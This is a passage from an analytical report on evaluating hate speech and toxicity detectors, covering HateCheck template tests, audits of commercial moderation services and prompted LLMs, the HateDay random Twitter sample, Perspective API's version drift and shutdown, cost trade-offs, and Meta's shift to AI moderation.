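Mixing in unrelated data can also do harm. When Bokaei and colleagues trained one model on all 14 languages together, macro-F1 rose by two to five points in English, French, German and Spanish but fell by 16 in Persian and Malay and by 13 in Bengali. Combining only languages that had transferred well to each other avoided these losses and raised scores by three points on average. However, they chose the groups partly from results on the same test sets, so the gain may be smaller on new data. Edman and colleagues' English training also made Qwen3-4B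 worse at classifying hate speech in other languages, while lighter training on 1,000 examples from each dataset kept it about level with the untrained model.

Another option is to generate the training texts. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes encoders trained on synthetic hate speech, which an LLM can write for many groups and styles at little cost. One of these encoders, DeBERTa-v3, had an F1 of 70.9% on HateXplain and 89.8% on another benchmark. But if HateXplain's offensive posts count as hateful, 59% of its posts are hateful, and flagging every post would give a higher F1 of 74%.

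For a platform that already has a fine-tuned encoder, the cheapest remedy is to label a few hundred of its own comments and continue training. Ren and colleagues tried this with 500 texts per language. Macro-F1 rose from 0.254 to 0.684 on Arabic MLMA. On English MLMA it rose from 0.431 to 0.510, only slightly above the 0.47 that flagging every text would score. The models then did much worse on OLID, where the English model's average fell from 0.795 to 0.435 and its three training runs ranged from 0.248 to 0.686.

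Keeping old examples in the training data prevented most of this damage. Models trained on OLID and MLMA together lost only three or four points on OLID and did about as well on MLMA as those trained on the 500 texts, although they needed several thousand labelled texts from MLMA. A platform that adds a new forum to existing ones should keep some of the old training comments and test the updated model on comments from both the old and new forums, while one that replaces its old comment system entirely can ignore the loss on old data.

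## Tests with constructed sentences

A low score on a new dataset rarely shows what went wrong. To isolate one cause, researchers write the test texts themselves. They change one feature of a sentence and check whether the detector's answer changes when it should. The invented comment about nurseries gives a small set of this kind:

| Change | Sentence | Hate speech? |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Men are useless with small children" | Yes |
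| Negation | "Men are not useless with small children" | No |
| Quotation | "Whoever wrote 'men are useless with small children' should meet my dad" | No |
| No group attacked | "These scissors are useless with thick card" | No |
| Different group | "Women are useless with small children" | Yes |

If a detector flags the first and third sentences but not the second, it probably handles negation but does not account for whether the writer agrees with the quoted words. A sample of real comments rarely contains pairs of sentences this similar.

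### How HateCheck works

The best-known collection of such sentences is HateCheck, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues published in 2021. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed people from civil-society organisations and chose 29 functions to test. Some cover forms of hate speech, such as threats or hate phrased as a question. Others cover harmless language that is easily mistaken for hate speech, such as slurs that members of a group have reclaimed.

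Most of the 3,728 sentences come from templates with a blank for one of seven groups: women, gay people, trans people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 421 have a version for every group, and all seven versions have the same label. The resulting 2,947 sentences allow a direct comparison between groups.

HateCheck tests for hate speech, not toxicity in general. It labels "I really can't stand women like you" as hateful and "You are human garbage" as non-hateful, so a toxicity detector that correctly flags the second sentence is marked wrong.

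Later test sets cover more languages or automate the writing of sentences. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) had an LLM write the sentences. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers languages of Southeast Asia. In one of its result tables, twelve prompted LLMs scored from 0% to 100% on hate expressed with slurs. Every score is a multiple of one eighth, so there were probably only eight such sentences, too few to rank the models reliably.

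### Scores by type of detector

HateCheck scores have risen a great deal since 2021. The figures below come from *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (Goldzycher and Schneider, 2022), *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland, 2024) and *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences that a detector flags and the share of harmless sentences that it does not flag.

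| | Year | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | – | 69% | 50% |
| Two fine-tuned BERT models | 2021 | 60% and 63% | – |
| Perspective API, older model | 2021 | 77% | – |
| BART, zero-shot inference | 2022 | 79% | – |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 2023 | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 2023 | 89% | 85% |
| Four LLMs, prompted | 2026 | – | 95% to 97% |

Both BERT models did worse than a program that flags every sentence. They had been trained on other datasets, so the test also measured how well they transferred to new data.

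The BART model of 2022 was trained on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text follows from another, and had no training in hate speech. Goldzycher and Schneider gave it each test sentence together with the statement "That contains hate speech" and flagged the sentence if the model classified the statement as following from it. Its accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 76.6% for Perspective API, but that lead depended on the wording of the statement. They had tried many versions on HateCheck itself, with accuracies from 66.6% to 79.4%, and the average of 75.1% was slightly below Perspective API's accuracy. Jigsaw has since replaced the Perspective model used in that comparison.

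Kumarage and colleagues asked LLMs whether each sentence was hateful, yes or no. Llama 2 flagged nearly all the hateful sentences but also more than half of the harmless ones. Falcon 7B was only 47% accurate. Longer prompts lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 89% to 84% with added context and to 80% with step-by-step reasoning.

The four 2026 models were DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, all from Chinese developers. Wang and Song chose them as suitable for labelling large amounts of text, so they are not necessarily the strongest available. Measured by balanced accuracy, their error rates were about a quarter to a third of GPT-3.5's. Part of the gain may come from contamination, since HateCheck's sentences and labels had been public for more than five years.

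Some of the remaining errors reflect a difference in definition. All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, while fewer than three would be expected if their errors were independent. Of these, 24 targeted an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage". The models' labels fit a broader definition than HateCheck's, and a platform that bans personal abuse would count them as correct.

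### Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

People who object to hate speech often quote it, and a detector that reacts to the quoted words will remove the objection along with the attack. For years, this was the worst result on HateCheck:

| | Errors on counter-speech that quotes hate | Errors on reclaimed slurs |
|---|---|---|
| BART, zero-shot inference, 2022 | 100% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 2025 | 94% | 71% |
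| Flan-T5, 2025 | 85% | 48% |
| Mistral, 2025 | 77% | – |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, 2026 | 16% | – |

The 2025 figures are from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), which averages each model's errors over prompts with different definitions of hate speech. A good overall score can be misleading. BART correctly classified at least 98% of the openly derogatory sentences, but it also flagged every sentence that denounced hate.

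Goldzycher and Schneider largely fixed this without training. Their software replaced the quoted words with "[X]" and used BART to judge whether the quotation was hateful and whether the rest of the text supported it. Accuracy on quoted counter-speech rose from 0% to 100%. On counter-speech that refers to hate without quotation marks, it rose only to 8.5%, even with all their other fixes. Together the fixes raised overall accuracy on HateCheck by 7.9 points. Because they designed the fixes by studying errors on HateCheck, they also tested them on ETHOS, where the gain was 10 points.

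Kumarage and colleagues counted an LLM's refusal to answer as "hateful", which probably explains some of the false alarms that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 raised on counter-speech. In 2026, MiniMax M3.1 Flash did answer, but it misclassified 27 of 173 sentences. In its explanations, it often identified the words as a quotation and then faulted the text for repeating them.

Reclaimed slurs are harder, because the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and an attack from another. Guard models also have different policies on them. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of moderation models, points out that Llama Guard 3's policy covers language that demeans or dehumanises people, so it should not apply when members of a group use a slur for themselves. ShieldGemma's policy names racial slurs as violations but permits positive references to a protected group, and a reclaimed slur can fit both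 descriptions. WildGuard's category for toxic language and hate speech has no definition. Flagging a reclaimed slur would therefore contradict Llama Guard 3's policy but could be consistent with ShieldGemma's.

### Identical sentences about different groups

The matching templates show whether a detector protects all groups equally. Wang and Song calculated an excess miss rate for each group:

excess miss rate = average over templates of (1 if the model missed this group's sentence, otherwise 0) − (share of the other six versions it missed)

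For women, the rate was 8.3 percentage points with Hy4 Preview, 4.4 with DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 with GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed two of the 325 hateful sentences about women.

The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but treated the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. An LLM's explanation doesn't necessarily reveal what caused its answer, but this kind of contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed the sentence about women, which is too often to dismiss.

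Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not clearly help. The excess miss rate for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes could be due to chance. The definition also did some harm because it doesn't mention immigration status. Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, with explanations that immigrants were not on the list. Checking which groups a definition leaves out before adding it to a prompt could help avoid this problem.

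Part of the gap for women may come from the templates. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A threat against "that woman" can therefore reasonably be read as personal, although HateCheck labels it hate speech. The templates don't explain every miss, since Hy4 also failed to flag "Women are just so sickening".

GPT-3.5 had the same weakness in 2023. Kumarage and colleagues found that 47.6% of the hateful sentences it missed were about women. Their percentages for the seven groups fit a total of 63 missed sentences, 30 of them about women, so GPT-3.5 missed roughly 8% of the hateful sentences about women and under 2% of the others. They conclude that the models had trouble understanding whom the hate was directed at, but they never asked a model to name a target. MiniMax's result shows that an LLM can avoid the problem,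 although Wang and Song call it structural because it has persisted since the BERT models of 2021.

GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This gap overstates any bias, because eight of the 13 false alarms on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On matching templates, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

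### Seven systems on 1.3 million sentences

HateCheck's seven groups are all ones that hate speech policies commonly protect. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, used 125 groups, including people defined by their education, social class, political ideology or interests, such as animal rights activists. They built each hateful sentence from "all" or "some", a group, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call to action. The paper mentions 55 phrases, but its totals fit 54:

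2 quantifiers × 125 groups × 54 phrases × 71 endings = 958,500 sentences

The test set contained more than 1.3 million sentences, including neutral and positive ones. The study compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, and the LLMs Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, all since superseded. The prompt for the LLMs deliberately left out a definition of hate speech.

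The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Scores varied most for groups defined by education, interest or class:

| Groups defined by | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Interest | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Class | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Race | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Gender | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.82 | 0.19 |

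Many hate speech policies don't protect the top three groups. One system may have treated an insult to uneducated people as hate speech while another treated it as rudeness, and neither would be wrong without an agreed definition. Scores also have less room to vary when the average is close to 1, which partly explains the contrast with sexual orientation.

The systems' scores are not on a common scale. Perspective API estimates toxicity, the moderation services report confidence, and the LLMs rated the sentences on a numerical scale. Fasching and Lelkes worked out from the results that OpenAI's service flags a text at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so of the two, only OpenAI's would flag a text that scores 0.5. A platform therefore can't tell from a difference in average scores how often two systems would disagree about removing a post.

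The systems differ more clearly on the positive sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" at 0.86 to 1.00 when the slur was one for Black people, while OpenAI's service scored them at 0.02 to 0.14. Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored it at 0.03. The paper counts high scores for such praise as false positives, but a platform that bans support for hate groups would want them.

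Because the audit has no human labels, it can measure how much the systems disagree but not how accurate they are. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, the two researchers are now comparing the systems with human judgements.

### Five commercial moderation services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, did use human labels. They sent five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024, mostly with texts from existing datasets. ToxiGen contains many subtle attacks, while the hate in HateXplain is mostly explicit:

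| | ToxiGen: false alarms | ToxiGen: misses | HateXplain: false alarms | HateXplain: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google Natural Language | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective API | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

The services missed many subtle attacks and flagged much harmless text that resembled explicit hate. OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen is doubtful because its reported accuracy of 70% implies a miss rate of about 54% on balanced data.

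Accuracy also varied between groups. The next table gives the AUC on ToxiGen, calculated for each group on a mixture of texts about that group and texts from the whole dataset:

| | Black people | Disabled people | Women | Jewish people | LGBTQIA+ people | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Google Natural Language | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
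| Microsoft Azure | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| OpenAI | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Perspective API | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Google's service performed close to chance for several groups. It flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Across services, Hartmann and colleagues found over-flagging most often in texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. The services often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's in particular tended to miss hate against Asian and Latin American people.

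Texts about different groups differ in more than the name of the group, so such figures can't show whether the name caused the errors. The audit therefore included 25,738 pairs of template sentences such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". The word "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average. Most other effects were smaller, and terms for Latin American people often scored lower than "white". Google's service showed no large effect for Muslims in these pairs, despite its poor results on real texts about them. Other words in those texts, or related terms such as "Islam", may have caused the false alarms.

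In this audit, Perspective API had AUCs of 0.83 on ToxiGen and 0.70 on HateXplain. Both datasets are sources for TRuST, on which Perspective API's result was near random. The audit and TRuST differ in their labels and selection of texts, but the higher AUCs in the audit make a fault in the TRuST test more likely.

### What template sentences leave out

Template sentences can show that a detector fails on counter-speech, but not how much that matters in practice, because the designers decide how many such sentences to include. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of the services' false alarms on ToxiGen and HateXplain. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of them, and reclaimed terms 0% to 10%. Together, neutral mentions of a group and factual descriptions of hateful topics were more common for every service. These proportions would differ on a forum where people argue about racism every day.

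Template sentences are also simpler than real comments because they are short, name their target and make one point. An error on one is good evidence of a weakness, but a correct answer is little evidence that a model can handle a rambling post full of slang and allusions. A fixed list also can't represent people who adapt their wording to avoid detection. Training on the templates doesn't solve the problem. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned a model on HateCheck's sentences, and it overfitted to them and did worse on ordinary hate speech data.

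Template sentences also lack a surrounding conversation. "Keep them out" is an attack in a thread about men who work in nurseries but good advice in a thread about wasps. The sentences usually don't identify the speaker either, although this information can change a detector's verdict. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added markers of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that some LLM verdicts flipped, more often for some ethnicities than for others. Verdicts from larger models flipped less often. A changed verdict may be right for reclaimed slurs, but the speaker's ethnicity should make no difference for most other texts.

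## Real-world samples and systems in use

Curated datasets and template sentences do not show how well a detector would perform on an ordinary day on a social network. Measuring this requires drawing posts at random and labeling every one, as Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) did for 240,000 tweets in *HateDay*.

### One day of Twitter

The samples came from the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. There were 20,000 randomly chosen tweets for each of eight languages, and another 20,000 for each of four countries where people mainly tweet in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three annotators per sample labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, after practising until their agreement (alpha) reached 0.7.

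The share of hateful tweets averaged 0.7%, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets that attacked no group were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language.

In August 2024, the team chose the most downloaded fine-tuned hate speech models for each language or country, up to five each. They compared these with Perspective API's identity attack score and two small prompted LLMs. The measure was average precision, or AUPRC, as in the Llama Guard comparison. A random ranking would score about 0.4% in English, the share of hateful tweets. These are some of the results, in percent:

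| | Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | Aya 23 8B, prompted | Best fine-tuned model | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| French | 7.3 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 37.7 |
| German | 5.8 | 5.9 | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| Spanish | 7.2 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 34.1 |
| Arabic | 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| India | 13.4 | 10.4 | 7.8 | 42.9 |
| Nigeria | 2.6 | 1.6 | 30.9 | 8.6 |

Perspective API came first in ten of the twelve samples. Its lead in the English sample means little, because that sample has only about 80 hateful tweets, but its leads in the French, Spanish and India samples are large. Tonneau and colleagues think it did well because Jigsaw designed it to work on unfamiliar, real-world text, unlike most academic models.

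Even so, the results were poor in absolute terms. The best model could not reach both precision and recall above 50% at the same threshold in any of the twelve samples.

The same models scored much higher on the usual tests. Average precision over all models and samples was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of the drop occurs because average precision falls when hate speech is rarer. A random ranking would score about 69% on HateCheck and 0.7% on the tweets. The three figures therefore don't measure how much worse the models were at recognising hate, though they do reflect what a moderator working through the flagged tweets would experience.

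Many of the errors were tweets that were offensive but not hateful. On average, these made up 32% of the 50 tweets that the best model in each sample ranked as most hateful. Other false alarms quoted hate speech or were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the conversation.

In ten of the twelve samples, attacks on political groups were over-represented among the tweets the models missed. The annotators counted political attacks such as "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, and these attacks made up 66% of the hate speech in German. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic datasets neglect political hate. But many definitions of hate speech don't cover attacks on political groups, so some of these misses may be correct under the rules the models learned.

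Shared annotation rules also seem to explain the result for Nigeria, the only sample in which a fine-tuned model clearly beat Perspective API. Tonneau had led the earlier project that produced that model, and the HateDay annotators worked partly from that project's definition and instructions.

The prompted LLMs mostly did worst, though they beat the best fine-tuned model in India and in Turkish. This is weak evidence about prompting in general, since the team used one prompt and two eight-billion-parameter models, which they chose to save computation.

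### How much people would have to read

Such detectors could still help if they were used only to select tweets for people to review. When moderators review the 10% of tweets that the best model scores highest, they find 70% to 90% of the hate speech in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. For English, they would have to read 5.1 million tweets a day. If they found 80% of the hateful tweets, only about one in 31 of the tweets they read would be hateful.

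Reviewing 1% of tweets would be much cheaper, but moderators would find only 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most samples.

A platform could do better than this because it has private models, user reports and information about who is talking to whom, none of which the researchers had. The sample also covers only text from a single day on one network.

### Romance-game communities on Weibo and Reddit

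Larger prompted LLMs did much better in a study of a narrower community. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined discussions of otome games, which are romance games made mainly for women where the player courts male characters. They drew 4,308 posts at random from otome and general gaming communities on Reddit and the Chinese social network Weibo. Two annotators who had played such games for more than six years labelled the posts, with a kappa of 0.84. Judging by the published scores, about 11% of the Weibo posts and 4% of the Reddit posts were toxic.

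| | Weibo: precision | Weibo: recall | Weibo: F1 | Reddit: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| COLD classifier | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
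| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B, prompted | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The COLD classifier was trained on the Chinese dataset of the same name, so its failure on English posts is unsurprising. Most of the Weibo posts it flagged were toxic, but it missed four out of five toxic posts there.

The prompted models had two advantages over the ready-made detectors. Their prompt included five worked examples, whereas the other detectors had no information about these communities, where players use a lot of slang and disguised spellings. The second advantage came from the annotators' rule for complaints about a game. A post that swore at an update counted as toxic only if it also insulted, threatened or harassed someone, including a fictional character.

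Zhang and colleagues tuned both systems on the test posts, choosing the thresholds that gave Perspective API its best F1 and the prompt that did best. Neither choice could plausibly explain a gap as wide as 0.45 to 0.82.

Prompting didn't guarantee a good result, however. GPT-4o did much worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini and caught only 10% of the toxic posts on Reddit. The 14-billion-parameter model did worse than Perspective API on both platforms. A team that tested only one of these two models could easily have concluded that prompting doesn't work.

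The experiment also does not show that prompting outperforms fine-tuning, because no model was fine-tuned on posts from these communities. Zhang and colleagues were concerned that a model trained on so few posts would learn the quirks of particular communities and events, and they left fine-tuning to later work.

They then used the best model for each platform to label 620,045 posts. In the general otome community, it flagged 22.2% of posts on Weibo and 3.7% on Reddit. The choice of detector strongly affects such estimates. The number of posts that a detector flags, relative to the number that are toxic, is

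flagged / toxic = recall / precision

GPT-4o mini's recall and precision on Reddit are both 0.78, so its misses and false alarms cancel out and its estimate of total toxicity is about right. Perspective API would have overestimated toxicity by more than half on both platforms. GPT-4o would have estimated toxicity at 45% of its true level on Weibo and 11% on Reddit, exaggerating the ratio between the two platforms about fourfold.

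### Perspective API as a measuring instrument

Researchers have relied on Perspective API for this kind of estimate. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 83 tested it as a detector. Another 140 used it as a tool: 50 to measure online debate, 29 to clean LLM training data and 61 to grade LLM output.

The suitability of the scores for these purposes is doubtful. The training labels followed a looser rule than the published definition of toxicity, and many researchers used the scores to measure something different from either, such as political incivility. In one study of tweets from members of the US Congress, Perspective API's highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33 against human judgements of incivility. In another study, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. The API also scored only the first 501 characters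 of each text, a limit its documentation didn't mention, so any insult after that point had no effect on the score.

Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without giving each version a number. Another team used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web snippets that researchers use to provoke LLMs into toxic replies. Around 10,000 snippets changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic snippets by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 LLMs in HELM, a widely used benchmark. A developer who compared a new LLM's score with an old published one could therefore have reported progress that came only from the change in Perspective API.

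The retraining was reasonable, since slurs and coded language change, but users couldn't tell which version had produced a score or ask for the old version.

Using the same detector to label the training data and grade the result is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer uses Perspective API to filter toxic texts out of an LLM's training data and later to check the LLM's output. Perspective API flags African American English too often, so the filter removes many harmless texts in that dialect. The LLM learns less of the dialect, writes less of it and gets a better toxicity score. The final check can't reveal the mistake because Perspective API would wrongly flag the same texts again. The 14-guard benchmark has the same problem because most of its labels are Perspective scores from RealToxicityPrompts.

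Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective API's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, including evidence of its biases; its closed competitors may be no better.

Jigsaw is closing the service on 31 December 2026 because, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat a measurement made with the service. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but they recommend using the scores only for comparison with older work.

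### The same risk with any hosted model

OpenAI's moderation endpoint could cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues requested "omni-moderation-latest", a name that stays the same when OpenAI replaces the model behind it. Someone who repeats their test next year may get a different F1 from 0.18 and not know why. Zhang and colleagues did record dated versions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

A dated version solves only part of the problem, because a provider can withdraw it. The verdicts of a prompted LLM also depend on its prompt, and rewording a definition there can alter them as much as retraining would. The same is true of guard classifiers that take a written policy. Hartmann and colleagues note that users keep track of prompts no more carefully than providers kept track of models.

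They advise researchers to use models with downloadable weights, to publish prompts and settings, and to test against human labels where possible. But a model with downloadable weights can still have a poor definition of toxicity. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective API, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released, so it reproduces much of Jigsaw's definition. It also covers only seven languages. They think none of the available classifiers has both a clear version history and a clearly stated scope.

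A platform that has to use a hosted model can at least watch for changes to it. It could send the same few hundred labelled comments to the service every week and compare the scores with those of the week before. A clear shift would mean that the model had changed, though small shifts may be random if the model is an LLM.

### Cost and speed

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, compared detectors on player messages from the online game Dota 2. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on 2,613 messages, which took 49 minutes on an ordinary processor. They also tested a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier that they had trained on Wikipedia comments.

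| | Accuracy | Time per message | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.81 | 35 ms | $0.50 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 100 ms | $5 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.79 | 713 ms | $1,400 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.91 | 1,100 ms | about $1,400 |

DistilBERT's lead over GPT-4 is uncertain. The GPT models were tested on only 100 messages, to save money, and an accuracy of 0.91 on 100 messages has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 is more certain.

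The costs listed for the two GPT models are doubtful. OpenAI charged far more per token for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, yet the table shows the same cost for both. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen list a slightly lower cost for GPT-3.5 with five examples than with none, although the examples make the prompt longer. Their claim that DistilBERT is more than 260 times cheaper is therefore only a rough guide, and both GPT models are now old.

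Anyone can redo the calculation with current prices:

cost = messages × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose a model costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens. A million requests, each with 300 tokens of instructions and message and a two-token answer, would cost about $62. If the model generates 300 reasoning tokens before each answer, the cost rises to about $300. Instructions usually make up most of the input, and the software resends them with each message, so a long policy or a set of worked examples can cost more than the messages.

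Speed matters most when a message must be checked before other players see it. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen put the limit for live chat at about 100 milliseconds. DistilBERT just meets this limit, while the GPT set-ups were all far slower. Delay matters less for a comment section that can hold a post for a second or two, and a platform can send many requests at once.

### Upkeep

A fine-tuned model costs little to run, but someone has to label its training texts and repeat part of that work as slang changes. In a game, a new character or a scandal can produce new insults within days.

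A moderator can add a new insult to an LLM's prompt the same day. The platform then has to test the new prompt, and test it again whenever the provider replaces the model. If the system retrieves similar examples from a database to include in the prompt, the platform also has to keep that database up to date. Fine-tuned models and prompted LLMs both need a steady supply of newly labelled comments, but prompted LLMs need far fewer because they use them mainly for testing.

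### Passing hard cases on

A hybrid system uses a cheap classifier for the easy messages and sends only the doubtful ones to a slower model. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen propose one with four stages:

1. A list of slurs and abusive phrases catches the most blatant abuse in under a millisecond. They expect this to be 5% to 10% of it.
2. A simple classifier allows messages with a toxicity score below 5%, removes those above 95% and passes on the rest.
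3. An LLM judges these, and if it is unsure, a fine-tuned DistilBERT does.
4. An LLM sees the remaining messages together with similar labelled examples. If it is still unsure, a human moderator decides.

The moderators' decisions then become new examples and training data.

The saving depends on how many messages go on to the next stage. If DistilBERT handled every message and passed 10% to GPT-4, the cost on the figures above would be $5 + 0.10 × $1,400 = $145 per million messages, about a tenth of the cost of using GPT-4 for everything. Stage three of the proposed order puts the LLM before DistilBERT, although DistilBERT is far cheaper and was at least as accurate in the study's own test. Reversing the two would probably save money without losing accuracy.

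The design also depends on well-calibrated scores from the early stages. Without them, the cut-offs of 5% and 95% don't make sense, and a support vector machine needs an extra step to produce probabilities at all. If the simple classifier allows a toxic message with high confidence, the message never reaches the LLM. To check for such errors, a platform could also send a small random sample of the allowed messages to the last stage.

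HateDay's data can be used to estimate how much such errors could matter. Suppose Perspective API passed the highest-scoring 10% of English tweets to an LLM instead of to people. At the invented prices above, checking these 5.1 million tweets without written reasoning would cost a little over $300 a day, far less than paying moderators to read them. But if the first stage passed on only 80% of the hate speech, as in the earlier example, the system could catch at most 80%, even with a perfect LLM.

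### Platforms move to LLMs

Some platforms have begun to replace both older classifiers and human reviewers. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, a user asked whether to switch from Perspective API to a general LLM and was told yes. Discourse's customers already use an LLM feature that, according to the same discussion, does everything Perspective API did and can adapt to each community's peculiarities.

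The largest change is at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, it announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years (Meta, 2026). Its examples were scams and illegal content, not insults or hate speech. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on LLMs. Meta said it would deploy the systems once they "consistently perform better than our current methods" (quoted in Social Media Today), and would then rely less on outside contractors.

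By June, Meta said AI did 50% of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which cites Axios. The Financial Times had reported a plan to give AI more than 90% of the review work for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026). That figure is not a share of staff, as Hutchinson's headline states, or of all content.

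Some Meta employees think the company's push for AI content moderation is going badly. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a November Guardian report in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their members. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that staff also told the newspaper that the AI systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that break no rule.

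Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. These figures are hard to interpret without the underlying error rates. They are also averages, and Meta didn't separate hate speech from scams or English from other languages. The company and its employees could therefore both be right, if the systems improved in English and got worse in smaller languages. HateDay tested other models, but its results make this plausible. The best average precision was 23% across five European languages and 9% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

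Outsiders can't settle the question without error rates for each language and type of violation. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, by the civil-society organisation ECNL, criticises LLM moderation for spreading largely without scrutiny. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) recall that their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked platforms in 2020 to keep automated moderation temporary, transparent and easy to appeal against. They now regard it as permanent. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, says in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it is preparing guidance for the industry on using LLMs in ways that respect free expression and reduce harm.

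## Experiments on why task-specific training makes a difference

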